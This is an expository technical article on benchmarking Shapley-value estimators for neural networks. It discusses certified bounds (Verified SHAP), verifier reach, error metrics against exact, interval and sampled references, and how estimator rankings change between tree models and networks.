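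The best type of bound propagation depends on whether the tester wants exact values or an approximate interval. On the four datasets where any method reached exact values, plain intervals were fastest, taking 257 seconds on the largest compared with 315 for CROWN-IBP. But on a dataset with 60 features, the half-range after 400 seconds was 28.8 per cent of the output with plain intervals and 1.1 per cent with CROWN-IBP. α-CROWN, which is tighter but slower, did slightly worse than CROWN-IBP, at 1.4 per cent, because it completed fewer splits in that time.

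### Timings against enumeration

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with the enumeration routine in the shap library. For each dataset, they explained ten test inputs using the marginal value function and 100 background rows. The table gives median times per input. The percentages are the half-range as a share of the network output being explained, and a dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

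| Dataset | Features | Neurons in hidden layers | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
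| Breast Cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Enumeration was faster for up to 2²⁰ coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP computed exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions and achieved a half-range within 10 per cent for up to 2⁶⁰.

A program that enumerates coalitions but stores only running totals avoids this memory limit. At the speed of the German run, which took 9 seconds for 2²⁰ coalitions, it would need about 36 seconds for Mushroom, 72 for Default and 288 for Auto. Verified SHAP took 25, 133 and 316 seconds. These estimates are rough because the networks differ in size, but they suggest that up to 25 features, the main advantage of Verified SHAP over the shap library's routine is that it uses less memory.

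Verified SHAP becomes faster than enumeration in larger games. At the same pace, enumeration would take 19 minutes for the 27 features of Steel, two and a half hours for Breast Cancer, 27 days for Annealing and about 300,000 years for Sonar. Verified SHAP brought the half-range within 10 per cent in under five minutes for all four. A tester may therefore prefer memory-saving enumeration for games of up to about 27 players, because it is simpler to write and check, and use certified bounds for larger games.

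The usefulness of the bounds depends on the size of the scores. If Sonar's 60 scores all had the same sign and added up to the whole output, the average score would be 1.7 per cent of it. An interval extending 10 per cent either side of such a score couldn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the output. Individual scores can be much larger than this average because scores of opposite sign partly cancel. A tester still needs to compare the half-range with the scores and with the estimator's likely error. In a separate run on the first Sonar test input, the half-range fell to 1.1 per cent within 400 seconds. This is far more informative, but still of the same order as that average.

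Stopping early saves little time on some datasets. The bounds for Default came within 10 per cent after 127 seconds and became exact six seconds later. For Auto, however, the bounds came within 10 per cent in about a quarter of the time needed for exact values.

### The digit image with 64 patches

The largest game for which Boetius and colleagues give an exact runtime has 64 players, each a patch of an MNIST image of a "2". The model is a small convolutional network, and missing pixels are set to zero. After 25 seconds and 120 rounds of splitting, the bounds showed which patches raised the score and which lowered it. The bounds were exact after 34 seconds and 512 rounds.

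With at most 4,096 splits per round, the program made no more than 2.1 million splits, so an average branch held trillions of coalitions. The program closed every branch because CROWN-IBP detected that v was constant on it, and it never had to split a branch down to a single coalition.

The constancy probably comes from the black background. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, and black pixels normally have value zero. If a patch contains only black pixels, replacing them with zeros changes nothing, so v doesn't depend on the patch and its Shapley value is zero. The number of splits supports this explanation, since 2.1 million is about 2²¹, roughly what a program would need to enumerate a 21-player game. Roughly 21 patches may contain parts of the digit, with the other 43 having no effect.

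If so, a tester could have found the exact values without bound propagation, by giving every patch that matches the baseline a score of zero and enumerating the rest. Checking for such patches is worthwhile before any exact computation with a single baseline. The number of players alone is a poor measure of a game's difficulty, because this shortcut isn't available for a photograph in which all 64 patches differ from the baseline.

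### Networks on which the method struggles

Boetius and colleagues report that the bounds stayed loose on three tabular datasets: HepatitisC (28 features), Lung Cancer (56) and Online News (58). The size of the network doesn't explain these failures. The Lung Cancer network has only two hidden layers of four neurons each. The Sonar network has two layers of 32 neurons and takes more features, but the half-range of its bounds was within 10 per cent after 13 seconds.

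These three networks also have the lowest test accuracies of the tabular classifiers in the study, at 25, 57 and 66 per cent. This may be a coincidence, but the success criterion could be part of the reason. It measures the half-range relative to the output, and low-confidence predictions tend to have outputs closer to zero, so an interval of the same absolute width counts as looser. Anyone using certified bounds should therefore record the half-range in the units of the output as well as in per cent.

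For the colour-image datasets CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the networks were large enough that Boetius and colleagues cut the number of branches per round from 4,096 to 1,024 and raised the time limit from 15 minutes to two hours. They present the resulting bounds as coloured maps of midpoints and half-ranges and give no table of runtimes. These networks are still small by current standards, with two convolution layers followed by fully connected ones, and the CIFAR10 network classifies only 69 per cent of test images correctly.

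The tabular networks are smaller still. The main Mushroom network has a single hidden layer of eight neurons, and the largest network in the table of timings has 192 hidden neurons. Verified SHAP allows exact tests with more players than the shap library's enumeration routine can handle, but these results don't show that it works on networks the size of those people deploy.

The activation function matters too. On Mushroom, Boetius and colleagues replaced the rectified linear units with two smooth functions, tanh and Swish, and also tried a ResNet, a deeper network whose layers add their input to their output:

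| Network | Within 10% | Within 0.1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear | 17 s | 24 s | 25 s |
| Swish | 18 s | 56 s | 70 s |
| tanh | 19 s | 61 s | 670 s |
| ResNet | 72 s | 188 s | 199 s |

A rectified linear unit outputs exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, which helps to make v constant on a branch. Swish and tanh have no such flat stretch, which probably contributes to their longer runtimes but doesn't explain why tanh took almost ten times as long as Swish. The last step is unnecessary for most tests, because the tanh bounds were within 0.1 per cent of the output after about a minute, which is precise enough to check any estimator with clearly larger errors.

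### Increasing the size of the network

Boetius and colleagues also tested how the runtime grows with network size. They trained networks with one hidden layer on Mushroom, doubling the number of neurons from 1 to 32,768. The largest network has about 790,000 parameters. For each network, they computed exact values for one test input five times, using the mean of the training data as the single baseline. The runtime grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

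The linear growth in runtime is encouraging, but the design of the test makes it likely. The total runtime is the number of branches times the time it takes to propagate bounds through the network for one branch. All the networks have the same 22 players, so the number of coalitions stays at 4.2 million. For a network with one hidden layer, the time per branch grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The runtime of enumeration would also grow linearly, because it would run each network on the same coalitions.

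The number of branches also barely changed, except for a jump between one neuron and two. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the networks learned similar decision boundaries, since most of them classify the mushrooms equally well. A network with 32,768 neurons may then compute almost the same function as one with eight. On a harder task, a larger network might learn a more complicated function, and both the number of branches and the computation per branch would grow.

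This experiment didn't test the effect of depth. Each layer can loosen the bounds further, so a deep network may need many more splits than a wide network with the same number of parameters.

### Predicting the runtime from the first bounds

A tester can often tell early that a case will take too long, because wide first bounds predict a long run. The first bounds take a single pass of bound propagation, before any splitting. For the tabular networks, Boetius and colleagues compared the largest half-range in these bounds, relative to the output, with the number of branches needed to bring it below 10 per cent. The correlation was 0.956 on logarithmic scales.

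The relationship makes sense because the first half-range reflects both how much v can vary between coalitions and how much width the bound propagation adds. However, it comes from about a dozen small networks and predicts the time to reach 10 per cent, not the time to reach exact values. Sonar reached 10 per cent in 13 seconds but did not reach exact values within the limit. For a new type of network, a tester should run a few inputs to the required precision to check whether the relationship holds.

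Using the first bounds to choose test inputs can bias the test. For inputs with narrow first bounds, v tends to vary little between coalitions, and such games may also be easier for estimators. A tester who drops inputs because their bounds are too wide should report how many were dropped.

### How far network verifiers reach

Boetius and colleagues expect Verified SHAP to handle larger networks as verification improves. The annual competition VNN-COMP gives an idea of what verifiers currently attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, came first. The networks in the competition include:

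- VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters;
- classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters;
- small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

These are the sizes of the networks in the problem set, and a tool that entered didn't necessarily solve every problem. The transformers are also far smaller than those in ordinary use. The team that proposed them cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

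A verifier that can handle a large network may still be unable to bound its Shapley values, because the input ranges are much wider. The transformer problems allow each colour value to change by 1/255 of its full range. Verified SHAP starts with the entire range between each feature's real value and its replacement, for all players at once. Many more neurons can switch on or off within such a range, so the bounds are much looser.

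Verification and Shapley values also require different answers. A verifier has to show that the output stays on one side of a threshold, so it can discard a region once it has proved this there, even if its bounds are loose. For Shapley values, every branch counts towards the sum, so the program has to keep tightening the bounds on all branches with substantial weight. Some advances in verification may therefore do little to speed up Shapley bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the newest addition to α,β-CROWN cuts the total running time by more than half on some control problems, partly by eliminating regions that need no further checking. Its tighter bounds for hidden layers could help Verified SHAP, but only if they take little extra time to compute, since progress was slower with α-CROWN despite its tighter bounds.

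Other explanation methods that use verifiers already run on larger networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) introduced FaVeX, which searches for features that can change without altering the prediction. It produces meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear activations. But for each query, the verifier only has to check whether a prediction can change, which doesn't require averaging over coalitions. The results are not Shapley values and can't serve as a reference for an estimator of them.

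The organisers of VNN-COMP scheduled another round for July 2026, so the tools may have improved since the 2025 results. Certified bounds can still be wrong, because the proof that they enclose the exact value applies to the algorithm, while the program may contain mistakes or mishandle rounding. The 2025 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and it included a set of problems, SoundnessBench, to test the verifiers themselves. Before using certified bounds as a reference, a tester should run the same code on a game with 10 or 15 players, compute the exact values by enumeration and confirm that they all lie inside the bounds at every step.

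## Scoring an estimator against a reference

An exact value, a pair of certified bounds and a long sampling run can each serve as a reference, and each needs a different error calculation. The rest of the procedure is the same for all three:

1. Fix the target: the model, the inputs, the output, the players and the value function, including the exact background rows.
2. Give every estimator the same number of model runs.
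3. Run each estimator many times on each input, with a fresh random seed each time.
4. Compute the mean squared error, the largest error and a measure of rank agreement.

### Targets, budgets and repeats

The background rows are part of the target, which is easy to overlook. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) explains which features determine the order in which a search model ranks documents. Its evaluation used one sample of background rows for the methods under test and another for the reference. Each sample defines its own value function, so part of the measured error is the difference between two sets of exact values, and sampling more coalitions would not remove it. Using the same rows for the methods and the reference avoids this problem.

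Budgets need a common unit because papers count "samples" differently. For their reference, Heuss and colleagues count each pairing of a coalition with a background row as one sample. Many KernelSHAP implementations count each coalition as one sample and evaluate it on every background row. With 100 rows, 1,000 samples mean 1,000 model runs for the first method and 100,000 for the second. Counting model runs leaves out the time an estimator spends fitting trees or training an explainer, so a test should also report total running time.

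The repeats show how much of a result is due to chance. If the errors for one player are unbiased and normally distributed, a mean squared error from ten runs is typically off by 45 per cent, and one from 100 runs by 14 per cent. Averaging over many players and inputs helps, but after a handful of runs, a 20 per cent difference between two estimators is weak evidence that one is better. For a learned explainer such as FastSHAP, each repeat with a new seed requires training the network again.

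With an exact reference, repeated runs can also separate bias from variance. Suppose the exact value is 0.5, and 100 runs average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the gap of 0.06 is three standard errors and probably a real bias. The squared gap is 0.0036 and the variance is 0.04, so nearly all of the squared error at this budget comes from variance. A larger budget would reduce the error until the bias dominates.

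### How two estimators can swap places

The mean squared error averages the squared errors over players and runs. The largest error takes the worst player in each run. For rank agreement, a common choice is Kendall's tau, the share of player pairs that the estimator puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Here are two invented estimators on a game with five players:

| | Exact | Estimator A | Estimator B |
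|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| Player 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Player 3 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Player 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Player 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 4 | 7.2 |
| Largest error | | 4 | 3 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.8 |

Estimator A has the lower mean squared error and ranks the players more accurately, but Estimator B's largest error is smaller. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total of 40. Which estimator is better depends on the use. A lender who must give an applicant the two main reasons for a refusal needs the top of the ranking to be right, and Estimator B would name player 3 instead of player 2. An auditor who must guarantee that no score is off by more than 3.5 can only use Estimator B.

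Rank agreement does not measure scale errors. An estimator that doubled every exact value would get a perfect tau of 1 here, despite a mean squared error of 113.6.

Heuss and colleagues' results contain such a swap. They compared several methods with a sampling reference on MQ2008, a dataset of search queries with 46 features. PointwiseSHAP averages the SHAP values of the scores of the top five documents. PointwiseLIME does the same with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on perturbed inputs. PointwiseSHAP's feature ranks differed from the reference ranks by an average of 8.4 places, compared with 13.7 for PointwiseLIME. But PointwiseSHAP's average absolute error was 0.006, about twice PointwiseLIME's 0.0031. Random scores had a lower average absolute error than both, at 0.0029.

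This is probably because the pointwise methods and the reference explain different quantities. Both pointwise methods explain the scores of single documents, while the reference explains how closely the order of the whole list matches the original, measured by Kendall's tau. A feature that matters for one often matters for the other, so PointwiseSHAP still ranks features fairly well, but the two quantities have different units, so the sizes of its scores need not match the reference. When an estimator's error is larger than that of random scores, it is therefore worth checking that it explains the same quantity as the reference before concluding that the estimator is inaccurate.

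Ranks are also unreliable among players whose exact values are nearly equal. On MSLR-10k, RankingSHAP's ranks were off by an average of 26 places across all 136 features, but by only 0.7 places across the reference's top three. Most of the other features probably have values close to zero, so tiny errors change their order. Anyone reporting a test should therefore give rank agreement for the top few players separately, and specify whether scores are ranked by signed value or by absolute value.

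Errors from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the metric has the same name. Boetius and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by the number of players, while Witter and colleagues divide it by the sum of the squared exact values. The first measure is in squared units of the model's output, so an average over datasets would mostly reflect the dataset with the largest outputs. Boetius and colleagues also report errors for two different kinds of Shapley value, with their largest errors computed for marginal values with 100 background rows and their mean squared errors for values with a single baseline, the average of the data.

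### Scoring against certified bounds

Certified bounds limit the exact value to an interval from l to u without saying where it lies inside. An estimate e therefore has a range of possible errors:

- The smallest possible error is the distance from e to the interval. It is l − e if e lies below the interval, e − u if e lies above it, and zero if e lies inside.
- The largest possible error is the distance from e to the farther end, the larger of |e − l| and |e − u|.

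Squaring each player's smallest possible error and averaging over players gives a lower limit on the mean squared error. Doing the same with the largest possible errors gives an upper limit. This upper limit may be higher than the mean squared error can actually be, because exact Shapley values must add up to a known total, which may prevent all players from having their largest errors at once.

Boetius and colleagues use a different formula for the Steel dataset, on which Verified SHAP did not reach exact values. Their "optimistic" mean squared error uses the distance from the estimate to the nearer end of the interval. This distance is the smallest possible error if the estimate lies outside the interval, but it is larger than the smallest possible error if the estimate lies inside, because the exact value could equal the estimate.

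This consequence is a derivation from their formula, not a result they report. The neuron v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2) shows the size of the effect. Partway through the calculation, the bounds on player a's score are [0.5, 1.5], and the exact value is 1:

| Estimate | True error | Smallest possible | Largest possible | Distance to nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
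| 1.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

For the estimate of 0.9, the "optimistic" error is 0.4, four times the true error, while the smallest possible error is zero. The measure can also reverse a ranking. The perfect estimate, 1.0, gets the worst score in the last column, and 1.45 gets the best. As an estimator converges on the exact value, its "optimistic" error levels off at the distance from that value to the nearer end, and a reader could mistake this remaining error for bias.

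The overstatement is at most the half-range, so the midpoint is a good enough reference when the estimator's errors are much larger than the interval. If an estimate is ten half-ranges from the midpoint, its true error differs from that distance by at most 10 per cent, and its squared error differs from the squared distance by at most about 20 per cent.

Bounds on an exact value can sometimes show which of two estimators is closer to it, even when their ranges of possible error overlap. If the exact value lies in [0.5, 1.5], an estimate of 1.2 could be off by as much as 0.7, and an estimate of 1.9 by as little as 0.4. Yet 1.2 is certainly closer, because the whole interval lies below 1.55, the midpoint between the two estimates. The same idea works for squared errors summed over many players. For each player, the difference between the two estimators' squared errors is linear in the exact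 value, so its extremes are at the ends of the interval. A tester can set each player's exact value to the end that favours the second estimator and add up the differences. If the first estimator still has the smaller total squared error, it has the smaller total for every set of values within the bounds.

### When the reference is itself a sampling run

For a large network with dozens of players, a long run of an estimator may be the only available reference. Such a sampling reference has an error of its own. Let φ be the exact value, e the estimate and r the reference. The measured error is

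e − r = (e − φ) − (r − φ).

If the reference r is unbiased and independent of e, the cross term in the squared error averages to zero, so the average measured squared error is the true mean squared error plus the variance of r.

Permutation sampling on player a of the neuron gives concrete numbers. Its variance after m orders is 2/(3m), so a reference of 1,000 orders has a variance of 0.00067:

| Orders in the run under test | True mean squared error | Measured mean squared error | Measured ÷ true |
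|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0667 | 0.0673 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0073 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.00133 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.000067 | 0.00073 | 11 |

A reference with ten times the budget of the run under test is good enough here, while one with an equal budget doubles the measured error. The added variance is the same on average for every estimator, so it doesn't change their expected ranking, but it makes large differences between good estimators look small. In the table, the run with 10,000 orders is ten times as accurate as the run with 1,000, but its measured error is only 1.8 times lower.

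A tester can use two independent reference runs, r₁ and r₂, to correct the measured squared error for noise in the reference. One way is to measure the error against a single run and subtract half the mean squared difference between the two runs, which estimates the variance of one run. Another is to use the product (e − r₁)(e − r₂), which averages to the true squared error because the noise in the two runs is independent and averages to zero. Both corrections need many players or inputs to be stable, and neither works for rank agreement.

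#### References that favour one estimator

The formula fails if the reference has the same bias as an estimator under test. Suppose the exact value is 0.5. A biased method averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unbiased method averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reference is a very long run of the biased method, which settles at 0.7:

| | Biased method | Unbiased method |
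|---|---|---|
| True mean squared error | 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.0425 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Measured mean squared error | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 |

The unbiased method is about four times as accurate, but it appears 20 times worse in the test. A longer reference run would not help, because the bias is the same at every length. The same error can occur with any method whose bias persists, such as an uncorrected tree surrogate.

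Shared samples cause a similar problem even for an unbiased method. If a tester runs 1,000 orders, uses their average as the reference and scores the average of the first 500 against it, half of the reference's samples are also in the estimate. The measured squared error is then half the true error, and it falls to zero when all 1,000 orders are scored. The reference therefore needs its own random seed and, preferably, an unbiased method different from those under test.

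#### A reference of 65,536 samples

Heuss and colleagues had to estimate their reference values by sampling because their models have 46 and 136 features. They used an established sampling method with 65,536 (2¹⁶) pairs of a coalition and a background row. To choose this number, they raised the sample size until the scores were stable, as measured by the standard deviation over three separate runs. Using 5, 20 or 100 background rows made no visible difference to stability.

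RankingSHAP uses KernelSHAP, so the reference did not come from the method under test. But three runs give only a rough estimate of any single feature's standard deviation, and Heuss and colleagues' stability plots cover only the dataset with 46 features. Stability across runs also doesn't measure bias. They advise some caution about their results because exact values may be unattainable even with a large budget.

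Their main result probably holds despite these weaknesses. On MQ2008, RankingSHAP's average absolute error was 0.0001, while the best competing method's was 0.0017. Noise in the reference would have to be very uneven to explain a gap this large.

#### A reference of 500 samples

A much shorter reference can make a second run of the same method look poor. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, built image classifiers that output a score for each of 49 patches along with their prediction. They compared these scores with a KernelSHAP run of 500 samples per image. Their measure, IoU@10, takes the ten highest-scoring patches from each side and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. The averages over ten datasets were:

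| Scores compared with the 500-sample reference | IoU@10 | Patches shared, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Second KernelSHAP run, 500 samples | 0.211 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 samples | 0.233 | 3.8 |
| Learned scores | 0.279 | 4.4 |

The last column converts each average into an approximate number of patches. Two random sets of ten patches would share about two, so two runs of the same method on the same model shared only one or two more patches than expected by chance.

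Yoshikawa and colleagues attribute the gap between KernelSHAP and the learned scores to sampling variance, and describe any single 500-sample run as a noisy estimator. If one such run is the reference, another method could therefore score better against it than a second run does. The second run's expected squared error would be twice the reference's variance, because both runs are noisy, while a perfect estimator's would equal that variance.

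Yoshikawa and colleagues suggest that the learned scores may be more accurate than a single KernelSHAP run, since training on many noisy examples can average out their noise. Their comparison can't establish this because the training examples and the reference both came from 500-sample KernelSHAP runs, although on different datasets, so any bias at that sample size would appear in both. Running the reference with 50,000 samples on a few dozen images would be a better test, as it should reduce the variance about a hundredfold.

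### Can an estimator report its own error?

Permutation sampling can largely be checked without a reference. It is provably unbiased, so its only error comes from sampling variance, which we can estimate from the samples. In the four orders from the earlier example, adding player a changed v by 0, 2, 2 and 1. These changes have an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so the standard error is 0.96/√4 = 0.48. The actual error is 0.25, well below the standard error. This calculation takes no extra model runs and works for networks of any size.

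The argument depends on the samples being independent and the estimator being unbiased, so it holds for some estimators only:

| Estimator | Can it report its own standard error? |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, MSR, SVARM | Yes, from one run, if it draws samples independently |
| Paired permutation sampling | Yes, if each pair counts as one observation |
| KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP | Approximately; separate runs show the variance but not the small bias |
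| LinearMSR, TreeMSR with cross-fitting | Yes, from separate runs; the parts of one run share samples |
| Surrogate without correction | No; separate runs show the spread around the wrong value |
| FastSHAP, DeepSHAP | No; repeated queries give identical scores |

DeepSHAP's score for player a of the neuron with threshold 3, for example, has a standard deviation of zero and an error of 0.17.

Boetius and colleagues remark that a single run of an estimator doesn't indicate its variance. That is true of the regression and tree methods they tested, as commonly run, but not of permutation sampling. To measure the spread, they ran each estimator 100 times at the largest sample size that fitted into memory. On the Mushroom dataset, this took 346 seconds for KernelSHAP and 895 for TreeMSR, while Verified SHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds. On Default, KernelSHAP took 123 seconds, TreeMSR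 132 and Verified SHAP 133. Ten runs would have been enough for a rough standard error, so the comparison somewhat overstates the time the estimators need.

Even a valid standard error can mislead when large marginal contributions are rare. Suppose a game has 50 players, and its value is 50 if everyone is present and 0 otherwise. Each player's exact score is 1. In each random order, only the last player to join changes the value. After 50 orders, about 18 players have never come last. Permutation sampling is unbiased, but it gives each of them a score of zero with a standard error of zero, because the sample includes none of their nonzero contributions.

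Standard errors also apply to one player at a time. With 60 players, about three exact values will fall outside their 95 per cent intervals even if the estimator and its standard errors are correct. A guarantee for the largest error across all players needs wider intervals. Certified bounds already hold for all players at once, so they don't need to be widened.

An estimator that is proven unbiased can still be implemented incorrectly. A program that uses the wrong coalition weights, or averages the background rows before running the model, converges to a wrong answer while its standard error shrinks. Only a comparison with known values can expose such a mistake. It is sensible to test the code on several games with exact values, including one with strong interactions among many players, and then rely on standard errors for larger games. A permutation sampler that has passed these tests is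 also a good source of sampled reference values, because it can also estimate their variance.

### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that can define an attribution: the value function, the reference input, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. For Shapley values, the first two matter most. A report on an estimator's accuracy should state them along with the details of the test:

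- **Target:** the model, the output, the players, the value function and the baseline or background rows.
- **Inputs:** how many there were, how the tester chose them and how many the tester dropped.
- **Reference:** exact values, certified bounds or a sampling run. For bounds, give the half-ranges in units of the output. For a sampling run, give the method, budget, seed and variance.
- **Budget:** model runs per input, the share of all coalitions they cover, and the total running time, including any training.
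- **Repeats:** the number of runs per input and what changed between them.
- **Errors:** the mean squared error with its formula, the largest error, and rank agreement for all players and for the top few, each with its spread over runs.
- **Interval scores:** the smallest and largest possible errors, if the reference is a pair of bounds.

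## Whether a result on small models carries over to larger ones

Suppose a careful test finds that one estimator clearly beats another on a network with 200 neurons and 20 inputs. Whether it would also win on a larger model depends on what "larger" means. There are three possibilities:

- more players, such as 200 words instead of 14;
- more parameters in the model;
- a value function with stronger interactions, or with interactions among more players at once.

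The first two can change separately, but dividing an input more finely can also change the interactions. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if eight pixels are all present, four in each of two patches. With patches as players, this is a two-player interaction, and paired permutation sampling gets the exact scores of 1/2 from a single order and its reverse. If the pixels are the players instead, it is an eight-player interaction, and one pair of orders gives 1/2 to two pixels and 0 to the other six, although all eight should get 1/8.

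No exact reference extends all three kinds of size freely:

| Reference | More players | More parameters | Stronger interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | No: about 20 to 30 | Yes, but each run is slower | Whatever the model contains |
| Invented games | Yes | There is no model | Yes, at will |
| Additive models | Yes | Yes | Only those in the formula |
| Tree ensembles | Yes | Yes, as more or deeper trees | Up to the depth of the trees |
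| Product kernels | Yes, thousands | Yes, as more training examples | Yes, but only as products |
| Graph networks | Dozens of atoms | Wider layers more easily than extra ones | Only among nearby atoms |
| Certified bounds | Somewhat further than enumeration | Small networks so far | Slower as v varies more |
| Sampling run (not exact) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more noise |

### The argument for doubt

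Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones if an estimator's error depends on the shape of v, and v has a different shape for small networks and trees than for the large networks people want explained. Both the errors and the rankings of estimators may then change.

The first premise is close to certain. Except for methods such as DeepSHAP that use the network's internal layers, the estimators receive only values of v(S) from the model. If two models have the same coalition values, these estimators behave identically on both, regardless of how many parameters each model has.

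A theorem by Witter and colleagues separates the influence of v from that of the number of players. It covers their cross-fitted estimators, such as TreeMSR, when they sample coalitions independently. Let n be the number of players and k the number of parts in the cross-fitting. With at least k²n/(εδ) evaluations, the sum of squared errors is at most

$$\varepsilon \times \text{a weighted sum of } (v(S)-g(S))^2 \text{ over all coalitions}$$

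with probability 1 − δ, where g is the worst of the k surrogates. For the same weighted misfit between v and g, twice as many players need twice as many evaluations. The parameter count doesn't appear. The guarantee is too loose for planning a test, since k = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1 already require 1,000 evaluations per player, but it shows what matters.

In one experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues kept the games and the budget of 10,000 evaluations fixed and changed only how much of v the regression could represent. With about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP's squared error was at least six times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, which has no interaction terms. On the breast cancer data, it was 62 times lower.

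The evidence for the second premise is weaker. It comes mainly from the finding mentioned earlier that interactions among many players are negligible in tree models but substantial in networks. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated these interactions from 100,000 evaluations using SPEX, an algorithm that searches for a small number of large Fourier terms and could miss many small ones in a game with 60 or more players. For trees, however, the structure of the model also supports the result, because a tree that tests at most six features on any path can't contain an interaction among seven.

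This comparison changed several things at once. The networks processed text and images and replaced missing players with a baseline, while the trees processed tables and averaged over 50 background rows. Because it compared trees with networks, it also doesn't show the effect of network size. The best evidence so far on size is the Mushroom experiment by Boetius and colleagues, which suggests that extra neurons barely change v on an easy task. The experiment didn't cover harder tasks.

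### Rankings that change and rankings that hold

Fumagalli and colleagues report errors that can be used to check the conclusion directly. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error divided by LeverageSHAP's on the same game, at roughly 100 evaluations per player. Values below 1 mean a lower error than LeverageSHAP's. "Tree-based" is the same type of estimator as TreeMSR, and a dash means the comparison has no result at this budget.

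| Game | Model | Players | Permutation sampling | SVARM | Fractional factorial | Tree-based | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | language network | 14 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 21 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Photographs | vision transformer | 16 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 15 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Real estate | trees | 15 | 16 | 97 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Breast cancer | trees | 30 | 3.4 | 109 | 0.02 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
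| IL60 (synthetic) | trees | 60 | 5.0 | 85 | – | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| CG60 (synthetic) | trees | 60 | 5.6 | 39 | – | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES | trees | 79 | 5.6 | 65 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | trees | 101 | 3.6 | 20 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

SVARM beats permutation sampling on both networks but loses to it on all six tree models, by factors of about 6 to 32. The number of players can't fully explain this, because the real estate game has 15 players and the two networks have 14 and 16. A likely cause is that SVARM's error depends on how much the coalition values vary, while permutation sampling's error depends on how much each player's marginal contribution varies. In a nearly additive model, the coalition values can vary widely even though each player's marginal contribution stays almost constant.

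The fractional factorial method shows an even larger reversal. On the real estate trees its error is about 190 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, but on the networks it is 15 to 21 times higher. This happens because the method assumes that large interactions are zero. Its optional bias correction reduced the error on photographs about eightfold but didn't help on film reviews.

Other rankings are the same in every row. LeverageSHAP beats permutation sampling, always by a factor of at least three, and OddSHAP beats LeverageSHAP. OddSHAP places first overall, with an average rank of 1.5, because it ranks first on the four tree models with 60 or more players and second on the other four games, including both networks. A benchmark with six networks and two tree models could have produced a different winner.

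### Estimators tested on small neural networks

Boetius and colleagues used Verified SHAP to compare KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR on neural networks with more inputs than networks in earlier exact tests usually had. They used the mean of the training data as the single baseline. They ran each estimator 100 times and measured its mean squared error against exact values, except on the Steel dataset, where they had only bounds.

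LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests with fewer players. In a separate comparison, LinearMSR closely matched LeverageSHAP, which also agreed with earlier results. TreeMSR's performance varied widely from one dataset to another. Boetius and colleagues group five of the datasets by how the three main estimators compared:

| Dataset | Players | Neurons in hidden layers | Pattern |
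|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | same as Mushroom |
| German | 20 | 8 | same as Steel |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | same as Obesity and Auto |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | same as Mushroom |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | same as German |

Neither the number of players nor the size of the network explains this grouping. German and Mushroom have almost the same number of players and identical hidden layers, yet they show different patterns. Obesity and Auto show the same pattern even though they differ by nine players. The difference must come from the functions the networks learned, so a tester can't predict TreeMSR's rank from a model's size.

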